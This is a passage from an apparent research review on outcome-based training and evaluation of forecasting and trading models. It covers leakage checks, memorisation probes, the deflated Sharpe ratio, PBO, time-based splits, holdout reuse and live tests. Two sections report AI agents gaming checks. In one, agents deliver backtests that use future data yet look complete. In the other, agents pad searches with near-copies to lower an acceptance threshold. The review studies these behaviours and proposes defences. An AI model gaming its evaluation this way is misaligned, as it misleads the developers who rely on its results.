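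In one published example, the TEMPO model predicted that the basketball player Patty Mills would sign a contract worth $6 million a year. Eight days after the decision time, he signed for $6.04 million a year. The model's evidence gave his scoring average as 8.3 points per game, when the real figure was 10.8. Such an accurate prediction from wrong evidence may be luck, but the model may also have remembered the contract.

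Zhang and Stadie argue that the trained models genuinely predict, because they score higher on the stock test than the untrained models score on events after the cutoff. But the two sets of questions differ. The stock test covers the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which appeared in the models' training data, while the later events come from 2026. A fairer test would give the later questions to the trained models too. If they did no better than the untrained models on those questions, memory would be the likely explanation for their higher stock test scores.

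TEMPO takes three to eight hours of training for each model and task, and it needs dated examples and a second model to check them. After training, the model needs no more compute per answer than before. For outcome training, though, an evidence list free of later information is not enough reason to trust rewards on events that the model may remember.

### When agents build their own backtests

These checks are harder to apply when an agent collects its own data and writes its own backtest. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave this job to four coding agents in *FINCosmos*. A simulated investor describes a trading strategy, and the agent has to find data on the web up to a fixed date, test the strategy and deliver the results, but nothing prevents it from downloading later data.

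Programs then check the files. The data check fails if any row is dated after the limit. Each trade must take place on a later date than the signal that triggered it, and a purchase can rely only on accounts the company had announced by the purchase date. The programs also recalculate the reported returns from the list of trades.

Of the 120 sessions with agents, 55 passed the data check and 63 passed the look-ahead check, but none delivered trades that reproduced its reported returns. None of the 150 total sessions, which include 30 with a model that had no tools, met all the requirements. Some of these failures were not leaks, because an agent also failed if it delivered nothing that could be checked, and 70% of the agents' turns hit a five-minute time limit.

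The 35 sessions that satisfied the simulated investor are more revealing, because their agents had delivered something that looked complete. In 15 of them, the agent used data from after the limit or made trades before their signals. Without the program checks, a language model judge would have accepted 17 of the 35. How good a report looks is therefore a poor basis for a reward in this kind of work.

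Agents can learn to pass the checks. One agent that kept notes between sessions passed all ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 attempts per task. But date checks do not catch every leak. For example, restated accounts stored under their original date would still pass.

### Memory probes and comparisons across the cutoff

A memorisation probe asks the model what happened without giving it any data. Wang asked models how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.52 for 2022, and the small Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.06.

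A high score proves that the model has the memory, but not that it uses the memory to forecast. For example, adding the companies' real names to the usual market data did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts. A low score does not rule out leakage either, because different wording might draw out more of the memory, so FinCAD searches for a good prompt.

Comparing scores before and after the cutoff measures performance on the real task, but the two periods also differ in difficulty, as in the *Profit Mirage* tests of trading agents. Combining this comparison with masking can better separate leakage from differences in difficulty. The following Brier scores are invented to show how.

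| Events | Real names | Masked names | Gain from names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| After the cutoff | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

With real names, the model scores 0.05 better on questions from before the cutoff than on questions from after it. Easier questions probably account for 0.02 of that gap, since the gap is 0.02 when names are masked. Real names improve the score by 0.04 before the cutoff, but 0.01 of that is probably legitimate knowledge, since names also help by 0.01 after the cutoff, when the model has no outcome to remember. Either way, the estimated leak is 0.03. The estimate is too low if the model can identify the masked names, and unreliable if names are more informative in one period than in the other.

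### The order of the checks

The cheap checks on data should come first, because a leak in the files would also distort any test of the model's memory.

1. Record when each item became available, and freeze the data. Every later check depends on these times.
2. Plant a few known leaks and run the replay on real decision days. Include the steps that choose the questions or stocks.
3. Read a sample of questions and articles to look for answers, especially in old pages that someone may have edited.
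4. Choose events from well after the model's stated training cutoff. If there are enough of them, the remedies for memory are unnecessary.
5. If older events are needed, probe the model's memory and compare masked and named scores on both sides of the cutoff. If the leak is large, use a point-in-time model where one exists. Otherwise, try masking or subtraction and repeat the comparison.
6. Repeat the third and fifth steps after training, starting with the rollouts that earned the highest rewards. The untrained model may seldom have used a leak that training has since reinforced.

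## How can a model overfit outcomes that contain no leak?

A model can overfit a data set that passes every leakage check by learning things that are true only of that data set. Training can store particular outcomes in the model's weights, or patterns that held by chance in one period. Developers can also overfit the data set by trying many rewards, prompts and training runs and keeping whichever scored best. Unlike the exploitation of simulator errors, both can happen when the data contain no mistakes.

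### Seeing the same outcome twice

Suppose an event had a 70% chance, given everything in the prompt, and then happened. The first time the model is trained on the question, 0.7 is the best forecast on average. The update then makes higher forecasts on that prompt more probable. If the question comes up again and the model recognises it, the best answer is 1, which earns a Brier reward of 0 instead of −0.09. A proper scoring rule favours the best forecast given all the information available to the model, which now includes some information about the outcome from the earlier update, so the reward begins to train recall even though it is still proper.

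A single pass over a question teaches the model little about its outcome. GRPO never shows the model the answer, so on a yes-or-no question the model learns little more than whether its forecast should have been higher or lower. Each further pass pushes the forecast in the same direction. If the model memorizes only the outcome of that question, its training score rises and its forecasts of new events don't change. Those forecasts get worse if the model also learns that confident forecasts earn more reward in general.

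### One pass, five passes or sixteen

Three studies that trained on uncertain outcomes handled repetition very differently.

| Study | Training examples | Passes | Rollouts per example in each pass | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 10,000 market questions | 1 | 4 | by date |
| Chandak and colleagues | 54,000 questions, mostly from news | 5 | 8 | shuffled within each question type |
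| Bereket and Leskovec | about 6,100 gene experiments | 16 | 4 | no dates |

Turtel and colleagues warn that a model "learns the future" when it is trained on old questions again, but they give no figures for repeated passes, although their DPO comparison made four passes through its data. Chandak and colleagues found that the order of the training data made no notable difference, but they did not report comparing one pass with several. Bereket and Leskovec have the best evidence on repetition, because they tracked the reward on held-out genes throughout training. For the three algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation, this reward peaked in the fifteenth pass, and the models were still well calibrated on the test genes.

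The update rule may explain much of the disagreement. On the same data, Bereket and Leskovec's held-out reward began to fall early when the update rule included the division. Turtel and colleagues tested algorithms with and without the division but don't say which overfitted. If it was the one with the division, extra passes would have increased its bias towards overconfidence.

News events also have an order in time, which gene experiments lack. On a second pass through the data, a model trains on January's questions after it has trained on March's outcomes, which may reveal the answers. One gene's result reveals another's only through biology, which is what the model should learn. But shuffling the questions exposes a model to later outcomes even on the first pass, and Chandak and colleagues saw no harm from it. Their validation questions came from July 2025, after all the training events,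 so a model trained on shuffled questions can apparently still forecast events after its training period.

Two smaller differences may also matter. Chandak and colleagues put a random number of article excerpts, from none to five, into each training prompt, which makes it harder to memorise whole prompts. Turtel and colleagues' version of GRPO kept resetting the reference model to the current one, so the penalty for drifting did not keep the model close to its starting point. A heavier penalty can't explain why sixteen passes did no harm, since Bereket and Leskovec's penalty was a fifth as large as the other two.

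Settling this would require training copies of one model with the same algorithm and number of updates, some on many questions once and others on fewer questions several times. Until then, a developer with few events can reasonably repeat them if they use a validation score on later events to decide when to stop training.

### A thousand questions about one election

New questions add less information if they depend on the same event. Before an election, a forecasting site may list a thousand questions about states, margins and turnout. If the polls were wrong in one direction, they were probably wrong in most states at once. A model trained on the results then gets hundreds of rewards that depend on the same polling error.

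A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that would average out luck equally well:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

*Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) applies it to trading strategies, with ρ as the average correlation between them. For forecasting questions, ρ is the average correlation between surprises, and a surprise is the outcome minus its true probability. The table uses an invented correlation of 0.1 between questions about the same election.

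| Training questions | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 1,000 about one election | 10 |
| 10,000 about one election | 10 |
| 50 about each of 20 elections | 169 |
| 1,000 unrelated questions | 1,000 |

After the first few hundred, more questions about the same election do almost nothing to average out luck. Rewording half of them so that "yes" becomes "no" would hide the correlation, but the model would still be learning from one unexpected result. The formula covers only how well luck averages out, and a thousand election questions still give a model practice in reading polls.

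An entire data set can share its luck in the same way, because it records only one course of events. Gençay's searches for stock-trading strategies used about 570,000 daily returns from 453 US companies, but the period they covered, 2017 to 2021, included only one pandemic. A policy of buying after every fall would have done well in the crash of 2020, because prices recovered within months. The data don't include a version of that crash with a slow recovery, and adding more companies wouldn't provide one, because most shares fell and recovered together.

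### The best of 100 worthless strategies

Overfitting by selection is easiest to measure in trading, where a program can test thousands of strategies on the same prices. The usual measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. A strategy that averages 6 percentage points a year above the safe rate, with a standard deviation of 12 points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

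A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio varies by chance. The standard error of an average over T years is the yearly standard deviation divided by √T, so the standard error of the measured ratio is about 1/√T, or 1 for one year of data and 0.45 for five.

Now suppose a developer tests N independent worthless strategies and keeps the best. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, gave an approximation for the winner's average Sharpe ratio:

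expected best ≈ (1/√T) × K(N), where K(N) = (1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(eN)).

Z(x) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability x, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. For 100 strategies, the two Z values are 2.33 and 2.68, so K(100) = 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53.

| Strategies tried | Expected best, one year of data | Expected best, five years of data |
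|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 |

Every winner in this table has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Most of the inflation in the measured ratio comes from the first hundred trials, and running 100 times as many raises the measured ratio by only about half. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) presents an online tool that demonstrates the effect by tuning a strategy on one random series and testing it on another, where it usually does poorly.

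### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this calculation into a test of the winner. The threshold is the Sharpe ratio that luck alone should produce:

SR₀ = √V × K(N),

where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies tried. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²) ).

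Here SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio, n is the number of returns, and Φ converts the result to a probability under the normal distribution. Both Sharpe ratios are per period, such as per day. The skewness s and kurtosis k correct for returns that are not normally distributed, so a strategy with steady small gains and rare large losses gets a lower score. A DSR of 0.95 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the threshold would do this well only 5% of the time, not that the winner has a 95% chance of being good.

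Gençay applied the test in an earlier study from August 2026. *What survives honest evaluation?* describes an agent based on GPT-4.1 that proposed 100 strategies for large US stocks, while the system logged every test. The best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on the years 2017–2021, better than the 1.15 from holding all the stocks equally. After 102 logged trials, the threshold stood at 1.21. Leaving out the small correction for skewness and kurtosis, the calculation is

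(1.69 − 1.21) × √5 ≈ 1.07, and Φ(1.07) ≈ 0.86,

which is short of the usual 0.95. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18. It returned 4.7% in those four years, compared with 40.8% from holding the stocks.

*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) explains that the formula assumes the measured Sharpe ratios follow a normal distribution and the trials are many and independent. The formula also needs a complete count of trials. If a developer tried 1,000 strategies but logged only 100, the threshold will be too low. *Machine Learning*, a paper on the investment firm AQR's site, therefore calls for researchers to disclose the results they discarded. The threshold is zero for a single strategy chosen in advance, because nobody selected it for a lucky result.

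Deflation does not detect leaks. Gençay planted a strategy that used the next day's return, and it had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of 1.00. The leakage checks therefore still have to come first.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

The deflated Sharpe ratio tests one winner. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) instead tests the habit of picking winners on a given set of candidates. The method comes from *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2017), by Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu, who consider an ordinary held-out period unreliable for investment backtests. fynance's *pbo*, a software implementation, follows these steps:

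1. Divide the history into an even number of blocks, typically 16.
2. Take half of the blocks for selection and keep the other half for testing. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways to do this.
3. For each split, find the candidate that did best on the selection half and look up its rank on the test half.

PBO is the share of splits in which the chosen candidate ranks at or below the median on the test half.

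Suppose we compare three strategies over four quarters. A gains 5% in each of the first two quarters and loses 3% in each of the last two. C loses 3% in each of the first two and gains 5% in each of the last two. B gains 2% every quarter. There are six ways to choose two quarters for selection and leave the other two for testing. If we select on the first two quarters, we choose A, which comes last in the test. If we select on the last two, we choose C, which also comes last. In the other four splits, we choose B, which comes first in the test. The selected strategy therefore comes last in two of the six splits, so PBO is 2/6, or 33%.

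The method makes no assumption about the distribution of returns, but it needs every candidate's returns on the same dates. Many of its splits select a candidate on later data and test it on earlier data, which makes sense only if the blocks are roughly interchangeable. PBO is also based on ranks, so it doesn't measure whether the winner makes money. In Gençay's 100-strategy search, PBO was only 1% even though the winner nearly stopped earning, because the other candidates mostly lost money and the winner kept its rank. In another search, on 39 exchange-traded funds, PBO was 80%, and the agent's strategy did deteriorate on later data, with its Sharpe ratio falling from 0.37 to −0.23.

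### Choosing checkpoints, rewards and prompts

The same thing happens when developers choose between versions of a model. Five rewards, four prompts and five checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) already make 100 candidates.

A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best validation score and then reports that score can overstate the gain from training. Suppose a run saves 20 equally good checkpoints, and any two of them differ by about 10 percentage points on each forecast, in random directions. On a question with even odds, this difference changes the squared error by about 0.1, up or down. Over 200 validation questions, the average Brier scores of two checkpoints would then typically differ by 0.007 by chance, and the best of the 20 would look about 0.009 better than their average. Successive checkpoints are usually more alike than this, which makes the effect smaller.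 But the smallest improvement from outcome training in the experiments described earlier was 0.015, so the reported score could overstate such a gain by more than half.

Bereket and Leskovec chose checkpoints by validation reward but reported results on separate test genes, so this inflation does not affect their published scores. All three of their algorithms without the division peaked at the same checkpoint, which suggests the choice was not due to luck alone, although the shared validation set could also explain the agreement.

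Chandak and colleagues separated their design choices from their test less cleanly. They made those choices on 207 questions from July 2025, in the middle of a test period that ran from May to August. The two sets came from different news outlets, but both could include questions about the same July events. Any overlap probably did little damage, because they compared only a few designs and some of the differences were large, such as the fall in "Unknown" answers from 40% to 4%.

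### Agents that search for strategies

A language-model agent can try a hundred strategies in an hour, but studies of trading agents rarely correct for selecting the best of them. Ren and colleagues found no deflated Sharpe ratios in the studies they reviewed. Kong and colleagues leave selection among trials out of their list of five common biases in financial research with language models. Of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined, the developers of only 50 reported splitting their data by time. Short tests make the problem worse. According to Ren and colleagues, a re-evaluation called FINSABER found that earlier studies had covered three to eight stocks over a few months, and that most of the reported advantages disappeared on more than 100 stocks over 20 years.

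Gençay's November study tested the effect of a correction in 53 searches by agents based on GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, each with a budget of 100 candidates. All 16 searches without the correction reported a winning strategy. In the other 37, a candidate had to beat the luck threshold, which the program recalculated after every trial, and 36 of these searches ended with nothing to report. On later data, the 95% interval for the selected strategy's Sharpe ratio included zero in all 53 searches. The threshold changed what the searches reported, but there is no sign that it led to better strategies.

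These results are weaker evidence that the threshold would accept a good strategy. Gençay did not include a strategy known to be good, so how often the threshold rejects good strategies is unknown. The intervals typically extended 0.9 in each direction, which rules out only very large advantages. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 would need about eleven years of later data to be distinguishable from zero, since 0.6 × √11 ≈ 2.

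Repeating a search does not solve the problem. In the August study, five separate searches all chose the same type of strategy, which trades on sudden rises in volatility. These were not independent replications, because the searches shared a model and a price history. All five winners made money on later data, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but holding the stocks gave 0.60, and none of the winners passed deflation.

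The agents also tried fewer distinct ideas than trials. With GPT-4.1, more than 60% of the candidates in a typical full search had returns almost identical to an earlier candidate's. By the formula used above for election questions, about 100 trials were equivalent to 10 to 32 independent ones, and a second measure gave 6 to 8. Correlation among questions leaves a model with less to learn from, but correlation among trials lowers the chance that any of them does well by luck. A threshold based on all 100 trials is therefore stricter than necessary.

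### Lowering the threshold with mediocre ideas

Gençay nevertheless kept the full count, because an agent could lower an effective count by submitting near-copies. Even with the full count, an agent can lower the threshold, √V × K(N), by submitting mediocre candidates, because each one reduces the variance V faster than it raises K(N).

Suppose an agent has tried 30 strategies whose Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. The threshold is 0.5 × 2.07 = 1.04. If the agent then adds 30 more strategies that all score exactly the average, the standard deviation falls to 0.35 and K rises from 2.07 to 2.35, so the threshold falls to 0.82. A strategy with a ratio of 0.9 now passes, although there is no new evidence about it.

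Gençay tested this by inserting 30 near-average candidates into twelve recorded searches. The threshold fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for V reduced the fall to 0.05, and a rule that the threshold may never go down prevented it. Stopping early also kept the padding from lowering the threshold. A search that ended once the threshold had stayed at or above the best result for three trials in a row finished after eight or nine trials, before the padding could begin. It cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80.

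The evidence that agents find the loophole by themselves is weak. Near-copies made up 69% of candidates when the prompt showed the threshold, 65% when it did not, and 64% when the threshold could not fall. Each setting had three runs, so the difference may be due to chance. But Gençay only prompted these agents and did not train them. If a developer used acceptance as a training reward, the updates would reinforce padding whenever it helped a candidate pass.

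## How is a training loop tested on data not used to develop it?

A correction such as the deflated Sharpe ratio estimates how much of a result is luck. A test on new data measures the result again without that luck, provided the data played no part in development. In outcome training, development covers the whole loop: the questions, the reward, the prompts, the stopping rule, and every setting changed after someone saw a score. If the developers picked a reward because it led to good scores on the test questions, the model's test score is too high, even if the model never trained on those questions.

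Developers also reuse the loop when a better base model comes out or more events resolve. With a good test, they can tell whether the next run is likely to help too.

### Random and chronological splits

The simplest design holds out some cases at random. This works for unrelated cases, such as separate arithmetic problems. But a prediction market may list the same question with several deadlines, and a random split can put one version in training and another in the test.

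Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, measured how much splitting days at random inflated a model's test score. Li generated 3,000 days of random returns and had a simple model predict the total return over the next 20 days from averages of past returns. The model found the most similar day in its training data and copied that day's result. The returns were random, so the true correlation between predictions and results was zero. Li then split the days at random into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. The measured correlation was 0.32, because neighbouring days share 19 of their 20 future returns and the model could often copy a nearly correct answer from the day before or after.

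When Li cut the history into five consecutive blocks instead, the correlation fell to 0.004, although the model still trained on as much data from after the test days. Only days near the edge of a block had close neighbours in training. But real events change over time in ways that random numbers do not, so training on data from 2025 gives a model information about what kind of year followed 2024 that no model had in 2024.

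A chronological split avoids this by training on earlier cases and testing on later ones. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used the first 70% of their stock data for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 20% for testing.

### Walk-forward testing

A single chronological split tests the loop on only one period, which may happen to suit it. Walk-forward testing repeats the split over successive periods. The developers might train on January to June and test on July, then train on January to July and test on August. At each step they rerun the whole loop, including the choice of settings, using only the data available by then. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) calls this method the gold standard for testing trading strategies. It also cites a comparison in which training and testing on many combinations of past and future blocks limited overfitting better.

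Li proves that any test that never trains on the future involves a trade-off between training data and test coverage. If every training run uses at least 60% of the history, the test periods can cover at most the other 40%. Walk-forward testing reaches this limit. If it covers the last half of the history in ten equal steps, its runs train on 72.5% of the history on average, compared with 50% for a single split with the same test period. The early runs still have less data than the final model will, so the average score tends to understate that model's quality. Li therefore recommends reporting the score at each step.

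For language models, the main obstacle is the compute required. Chandak and colleagues' final run took about 1,000 GPU-hours, so ten steps of that size would take about 10,000. All the steps must also come after the base model's training cutoff, which may leave only a few months of history.

Loops that go through the data once in date order can use a test that takes fewer resources. The program records the model's score on each question before training on it, so every question is used for both testing and training. This works only if the model has not yet trained on any outcome from after the question's decision time. It tests how well the weights improve, but not the reward or the settings, which stay the same throughout.

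### Removing overlapping cases

A chronological split can still leak information at the boundary, because an outcome arrives later than its forecast. The table shows a timeline for invented questions that each resolve within a month of the forecast.

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | open | open | open | resolve | | | | | | | |
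| Validation | | | | | open | resolve | | | | | |
| Test | | | | | | | open | open | resolve | | |
| Live test | | | | | | | | | | open | resolve |

Questions open and the model makes its forecasts in the months marked "open", and only the remaining outcomes arrive in the months marked "resolve". The base model's training cutoff must be before January, and the developers must freeze the system before October.

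A question from 20 April goes into none of the sets. It could resolve in mid-May, after the validation forecasts have begun, so it can't be used for training. It can't be used for validation either, because the model has trained on outcomes from late April. Developers should drop all such questions, including those that resolved quickly, because keeping the quick ones would favour events that happened over events that did not.

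Financial researchers call the removal of overlapping cases purging, and an extra gap next to the test period an embargo. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) describes a simple version that removes five days on each side of every test block. In Li's random data, the false correlation was 0.34 when only the test day was removed from training. It fell to 0.13 when the nearest two days on each side were also removed, to 0.01 with the nearest ten removed, and to about zero with the nearest 16 removed.

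Li suggests a gap equal to the time an outcome takes plus two to three times the period in which the correlation between market conditions halves. If outcomes take 20 days and the correlation halves every 10 days, the gap would be 40 to 50 days. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) requires a gap at least as long as the prediction period and fixes its length before the evaluation. Otherwise, developers could try several gaps and keep the one with the best score.

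Training and test data can overlap in more than their dates. If a data set contains forecasts of one event made on several dates, they all belong in the same set, whether training or test. A trading strategy can also carry open positions from the training period into the test period, so the test includes profits from earlier decisions.

### New sources and new rules

A model trained on questions from Forbes and CNN may learn which kinds of events those outlets report, and testing it on later questions from the same outlets would not reveal this. This is why Chandak and colleagues tested on other outlets, such as Al Jazeera and NDTV. But different outlets report the same events, so new sources are useful only if the test questions also come from later dates.

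Zhou and colleagues tested their stock-trading system on ten cryptocurrencies over a new period, without further training. A good result in such a test is strong evidence of transfer, but after a bad one, developers would not know whether the new market or the new period had caused the failure.

In games, developers can also change the rules for a test. Liu and colleagues tested their Freeciv judge under unfamiliar rules. For instance, creating settlers took one citizen from a city instead of two. They tested the agent that plays the game from new starting positions but under familiar rules, so its results could depend on strategies that work only under those rules.

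### How repeated use wears out a test set

Nobody scores a model on a locked test set until the design is final. Developers who change the loop in response to a test score start fitting it to the test questions. Turtel and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2025 when they compared four training algorithms on their 1,265 test questions, trained the best one on more data, and scored it on the same questions. If all four had been equally good, the best would have looked better than average by only about 0.003 Brier points through luck, assuming two models' scores on a question typically differ by 0.15. The gain from training was 0.016, so the bias is small here.

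The damage grows much faster if developers combine information from many scores. If 100 programs guess at random on a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best will get about 54% right by luck. A developer who sees only each program's overall score, not the correct answers, could reverse every program that got less than half right and then take a majority vote of all 100. The vote would get about 60% right on the test but 50% on new questions.

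Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that it is easy to correct for many trials if the developers fixed the list of candidates in advance, but not if each candidate depends on earlier scores. Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the developers and the held-out data:

1. The developers submit a model, and the program compares its average score on the training set with its average on the held-out set.
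2. If the difference is below a threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, the program returns the training score. The developers learn only that the two scores roughly agree.
3. If the difference is larger, the program returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, the program stops answering.

For example, if a model scores 0.180 in training and 0.184 on the held-out set, the developers will probably see only the training score, 0.180. They learn something new about the held-out set mainly when a model has overfitted.

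The number of models that Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number that fail the check can grow only with the square of that size, a limit that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) tries to overcome. For forecasting, the constants in the proof matter more than these growth rates. The theorem requires about 55 million held-out cases to check 100 models with a budget of ten failures and 95% confidence that every answer is within 0.05 of the truth. No forecasting test comes close to that size, though this is a worst-case guarantee and the method can help with far fewer cases.

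The theory also assumes that all cases are independent draws from the same source, but events from different months are not. If the held-out months are harder to predict than the training months, every model will fail the check and use up the budget, even if none of them has overfitted.

Two simpler measures suit forecasting better. One is to reveal less about test results, for instance only whether a model passed. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) uses pass/fail tests of this kind for trading strategies. Only strategies that pass most of their walk-forward steps, with no catastrophic loss in any step, reach the final data. The other measure is to replace the test set. New events resolve every month, so developers can turn an overused test set into a validation set and collect new questions for testing.

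### Six protocols compared

The table compares how six studies kept their tests separate from development.

| Study | What separated the test from training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | Every test forecast came after the last training outcome | The team compared algorithms on the test questions |
| *Future-as-Label* | Test forecasts started two days after the last training forecasts, and one test set came from Metaculus | Some training outcomes could fall in the test period |
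| Chandak and colleagues | Later months and new outlets, with no look at the test until the end | The validation questions came from the middle of the test period |
| Liu and colleagues | 45 unseen games | The playing agent faced only one set of rules |
| Levy | The last 128 questions of a single pass | No separation by date |
| Zhou and colleagues | Later dates, a new market and three months of live paper trading | The live period was short |

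In their 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues also used OpenAI's o3 to find test questions whose news gave away later information, and removed those questions. A clean test set is valuable even if some leaks remain in the training data, because a model that has learned to look for leaks will not benefit from that habit in the test.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues plotted test scores throughout training, so they could have stopped when the scores were best, despite their fixed procedure. They apparently did not, because the tested model is labeled 160, which is the number of updates in one pass through 5,120 questions at 32 questions per update.

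Chandak and colleagues protected their test set most carefully, but they separated training and test data less strictly by date. They left a one-month safety gap between the news the model saw and the date a question resolved, so the news for a test question that resolved in mid-May stopped in mid-April. However, the model had already trained on outcomes from later in April.

Levy regrets not separating the questions by date but says, without giving figures, that in practice this has not affected results. The claim is plausible for the experiment with market prices, because its labels were current prices, not later outcomes. The remaining risk is that closely related markets ended up on both sides of the split. In a loop that trains on outcomes, a random split also lets the model learn what happened after the test forecasts, so Levy's experience is not a good reason to skip separating the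 questions by date there.

### How many questions does a test need?

Turtel and colleagues' best Brier score in 2025 was 0.190, with a 95% interval from 0.178 to 0.203. The margin is therefore about 0.0125 on 1,265 questions. The margin for an average is

margin = 1.96 × s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores on single questions and n is the number of questions. Solving for s gives about 0.23. A test of 302 questions, the size of Chandak and colleagues' test, would have a margin of 0.026 if yes-or-no scores varied as much.

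To compare two models, it is better to score both on the same questions and average the differences. Some questions are hard for every model, and this shared difficulty cancels out. The number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d² / Δ²,

where d is the standard deviation of the differences and Δ is the true gap between the models. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With d = 0.15 and a gap of 0.01, the test needs about 1,760 questions. If each model had its own questions, it would need about 8,100 per model.

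| Test questions | Margin on one score | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 302 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| 500 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 1,265 | 0.0125 | 0.012 |
| 1,760 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 7,060 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The value of 0.15 is an assumption. The significance levels Turtel and colleagues published for their comparison with o1 imply a value between about 0.15 and 0.2. At 0.2, detecting a gap of 0.01 takes about 3,100 questions.

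The real margins of error are wider when questions are related. If a test has ten questions about each event and their surprises have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,265 questions give only as much precision as 666 independent ones. Researchers often account for this by resampling whole events instead of single questions when they calculate the interval. Liu and colleagues resampled whole games to calculate the interval for their judge.

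Adding test questions does not reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between training runs. With the judge reward and 80 turns left, Liu and colleagues' three runs gained 5.4, 9.9 and 11.6 points. Liu and colleagues played eight games from each of the 45 test positions, which averages out most of the luck within games. But with only three runs, the 95% interval for the loop's average gain still extends from about 1 to 17 points. One reward beating another in all three runs is also weak evidence that it is better, because if the two were equally good, one or the other would win all three a quarter of the time.

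### Control runs and simple baselines

A large, clean test can show that a model improved without showing why. Control runs help explain the improvement, and the most useful kind repeats the training with outcomes shuffled among the questions, much like the random-label control in Turtel and colleagues' DPO study.

Training on shuffled outcomes can still improve a model, because it can learn how often events happen in general. A stricter control shuffles outcomes only within each topic and month, so the model can also learn the usual rates for topics such as sport or politics. Any further gain from training on the real outcomes comes from telling similar events apart.

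The control has to go through the same selection as the real run. If developers pick the best of 20 checkpoints for the real run and take the last checkpoint for the control, the real run has an unfair advantage. Liu and colleagues trained with their simple rewards and with their judge reward for the same number of updates in every phase, with 64 games per update.

Simple baselines need no training run. For forecasts, they include the share of "yes" outcomes in the training period, the untrained model with its probabilities recalibrated, and the median of several untrained forecasts. The share has to come from the training period because the test period's share is unknown when the forecasts are due. A market price used for comparison must also come from the same time as the model's latest information. Turtel and colleagues used the Polymarket price from the exact moment the model's news ended,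 since a later price would reflect later news.

The baseline for a decision-making model can be a short script or a passive strategy. Zhou and colleagues compared their system with 22 other methods and two buy-and-hold strategies. In Raghuvanshi and colleagues' simulated shop, a simple checklist beat the trained model. Comparing the trained model only with the untrained one would not have shown this.

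### Live tests

In a live test, the developers freeze the system and record its decisions before the outcomes occur. No archive, search engine or base model can contain those outcomes, so the test doesn't need the usual checks for look-ahead leakage. Zhou and colleagues used a base model from March 2026 and ran simulated trades from April to June.

The main drawback of live testing is the time it takes. In spring 2026, the professional forecasters and the bots on Metaculus answered 99 of the same questions, and at that rate 1,760 questions would take about 18 tournaments. Han and colleagues' *FutureWorld* collects 500 questions a day and would need four days. But those questions resolve within a day, and many depend on the same weather or markets, so a quick live test is weak evidence of how well a model forecasts next year's events.

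Trading tests take even longer. In a three-month test, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 2, so the true ratio must be about 4 or higher to be clearly distinguishable from zero. Zhou and colleagues' system had a ratio of 5.1 in its stock backtest, so three months could be enough to confirm a ratio that high. For a strategy with a ratio of 1, the test would need to run for four years. By then, the developers would probably have replaced the base model, so the result would apply to a system no longer in use.

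A live test also covers only what happens while it runs, so a test over three calm months does not show how a policy would act in a crash. Because simulated trades do not move prices, they cannot show how much a large order would cost.

Live results can also suffer from selection. A company that runs twenty live tests and publishes the best one has the same problem as a developer who picks the best of twenty backtests. Zhou and colleagues published their results after the trading period had ended, so readers have to trust that the decisions were not changed later and that there were no other attempts. Public tournaments give better protection because the organisers receive every forecast before the outcome and can publish every entrant's score.

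## Does a good outcome show that the reasoning behind it was good?

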